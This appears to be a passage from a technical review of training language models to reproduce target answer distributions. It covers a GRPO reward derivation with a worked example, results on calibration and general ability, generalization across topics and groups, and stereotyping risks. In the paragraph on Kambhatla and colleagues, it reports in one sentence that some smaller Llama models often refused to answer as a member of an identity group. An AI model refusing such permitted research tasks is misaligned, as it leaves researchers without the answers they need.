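GRPO, which compares several responses to one prompt, illustrates the problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose a developer scores the whole group on how closely it matches the target and gives every response that score, say 0.7. The average is also 0.7, so every response gets zero and the model learns nothing.

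Arabi and colleagues derive a separate reward for each answer from the squared distance between the model's probabilities π(y) and the target q(y):

D = Σ (π(y) − q(y))²

1. If training changes each probability by a small amount Δπ(y), D changes by Σ 2(π(y) − q(y)) Δπ(y).
2. A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so the sum becomes Σ π(y) · 2(π(y) − q(y)) Δ ln π(y). This is an average over answers sampled from the model.
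3. Reinforcement learning changes the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. To make D fall, the reward must be the factor from step 2 with its sign reversed, 2(q(y) − π(y)).
4. The developer usually can't calculate π(y), so the method estimates it as p̂(y), the share of the *other* samples in the group that gave the same answer. The reward is

r(y) = 2(q(y) − p̂(y))

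Leaving out the sample that receives the reward prevents a bias toward fewer answers.

Suppose the target is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and a group of 11 samples contains eight As, three Bs and no Cs. For each A, seven of the other ten samples are also A, so its reward is 2(0.5 − 0.7) = −0.4. For each B, two of the other ten are B, so its reward is 2(0.3 − 0.2) = +0.2. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, about −0.24, from each sample's reward.

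| Answer | Target | Samples | Share of the other ten | Reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.44 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | – | none | none |

C's probability most needs to increase, but C gets no direct credit because the model never produced it. It can still gain indirectly when A loses probability, since the probabilities must sum to 1. Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64, which makes missing answers less common, but an answer that the model gives 1% of the time will still be missing from about half of those groups.

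The size of the reward matters for rare answers. When Arabi and colleagues rewarded only the direction of the error, with +1 for an answer that was too rare and −1 for one that was too common, the model did about as well on most targets as it did with the full reward. But on distributions with many rare outcomes, its median TV distance ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. They also tried scoring four subgroups separately so that the scores would differ, but this didn't reduce the error on most kinds of distribution.

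Training with the full reward reduced the small Qwen model's rate of heads from 67.8% to 4.1% for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. That is still about eight times the correct rate. On the training targets, excluding those with many rare outcomes, the median excess TV (the distance beyond what chance would produce) fell from 0.477 to 0.101. The table shows results for five kinds of distribution not used in training and for two tests of general ability.

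| | Excess TV | Exam questions (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Cross-entropy training | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy training matched the training targets more closely than reinforcement learning did, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Reinforcement learning probably did less damage partly because it only adjusts answers the model already gives, and here a KL penalty also kept the model close to its starting point. Spectrum Tuning uses cross-entropy without similar damage, but it starts from a base model, which has no assistant training to lose.

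Arabi and colleagues also trained the model on prompts that stated how a country's people had answered a poll question, or which colored balls were in an urn. This removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV on new prompts of the same kinds, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. Most of these prompts stated the target, so the results mainly show that a model can learn to draw from a distribution it is given. When the prompts left out the percentages and the model had to infer them, training still removed 56% to 69% of the error.

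### Free-form answers

All the reinforcement-learning results above involve a fixed list of answers. Arabi and colleagues suggest extending their reward to free text by measuring how similar two responses are, but have not tried it.

Jo tested short open-ended answers, using questions from the game show *Family Feud*. When 100 people were asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Most answers take several tokens, so Jo set a target for the first token, then for the second token given the first, and so on. On new questions, the average total variation distance fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%.

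*PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan et al., 2026) trains models to match the style of human writing in longer responses. The method groups human responses by language, type of conversation and length, then measures linguistic features of each group. Training penalizes a response whose features fall outside the range of the middle 80% of human responses. In seven of eight combinations of model and language, a version of this method had the best combined score for usefulness and naturalness. But a model that gave the same typical response every time would incur no penalty, so the method can't ensure that positions or ideas appear in the right proportions.

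### What carries over to new questions

Training on opinion surveys carries over well to similar questions. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on OpinionQA, and its average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones. Choosing the best single temperature for the model without this training gave 0.17. More than half the improvement on new questions could therefore come from spreading out the answers, which requires no knowledge of public opinion.

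The same caution applies to new topics. Jo trained separate models on eight topics, including religion, technology and the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested each on the others. Predictions improved for almost every pair of training and test topics. The largest gains were between related topics. For example, training on politics or the pandemic improved predictions about trust in institutions. This suggests the models learned something about how opinions are connected, but the smaller gains between distant topics may come only from flatter distributions.

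Training helps less on new kinds of distribution. Arabi and colleagues removed 79% of the excess TV on most training targets, 67% on the same families of distribution with new parameters, and 36% on new families.

Predicting the answers of new groups is a different test, because the model has to capture how their views differ from other people's. Suh and colleagues did not train on any age groups, but for each of the four they tested, training closed between 38% and 55% of the gap between the persona prompt and a second sample of people. They also checked whether the models responded to the group label or just became more accurate for everyone. Among real respondents, groups with similar levels of education answer more alike than groups with very different levels. The trained model's answers followed this pattern, even for four education groups left out of training, but the base model's did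 not. All of these groups are American, so the results provide little evidence about other countries.

Training can also affect tasks that seem unrelated. After Jo's training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on MMLU, perhaps because it had learned to spread its probability over answer letters even when only one was right. Training on *Family Feud* improved MMLU scores but made longer responses worse. The model cut off about one story in three, and when asked for a joke it often gave the setup without a punchline ("Why did the scarecrow win an award?"). It probably learned to stop early because the training answers were only a few words long. Larger models may be less affected, but a developer should still test the model on ordinary requests after this kind of training.

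### Groups and stereotypes

A persona prompt usually gives one or two facts about a person, and a model can easily exaggerate how much those facts determine the person's views. In the car-free example, 80% of non-owners favor broad expansion, so a model that gives this answer for every non-owner is stereotyping them. The citywide figures may not reveal the error, because the total is still 50/30/20 if the model's car owners split 33/40/27 instead of 40/35/25.

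Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that models exaggerate the differences between groups, because their correction made predictions both more accurate and less variable. The evidence is indirect, since moving every prediction toward a uniform split would have a similar effect. Some of the smaller Llama models often refused to answer as a member of an identity group, which left gaps in the results.

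Training on a group's full distribution is a better safeguard than training on its most popular answer, because the target includes members who disagree with the majority. This requires good data for each group. Kambhatla and colleagues also fitted their correction to five survey distributions instead of the full set. When the prompts named no group, the groups for which accuracy fell most included Southeast Asians, Black and Hispanic Americans, and people who had not finished high school. When the prompts named a group, accuracy fell most for groups such as Northern and Western Europeans, Australians and New Zealanders, and people with higher education. No loss exceeded 2.4 points, and none was statistically significant.

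Collections of community models carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set could reinforce stereotypes, and that someone could add a model trained on hateful posts. A developer who lets outsiders contribute models therefore needs a way to reject harmful ones.

Even a perfectly accurate group distribution can stereotype an individual user. Suppose an assistant guesses that a user owns a car and draws an opinion from the owners' 40/35/25 split. The chance that it matches the user's own view is

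0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² ≈ 0.35

The group's distribution works for simulating a thousand car owners, but it is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest using a person's past opinions instead, and Spectrum Tuning trains models to do this. The gain so far is small. Sorensen and colleagues' tuned version of Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from their earlier ones with 42.6% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the assistant version.
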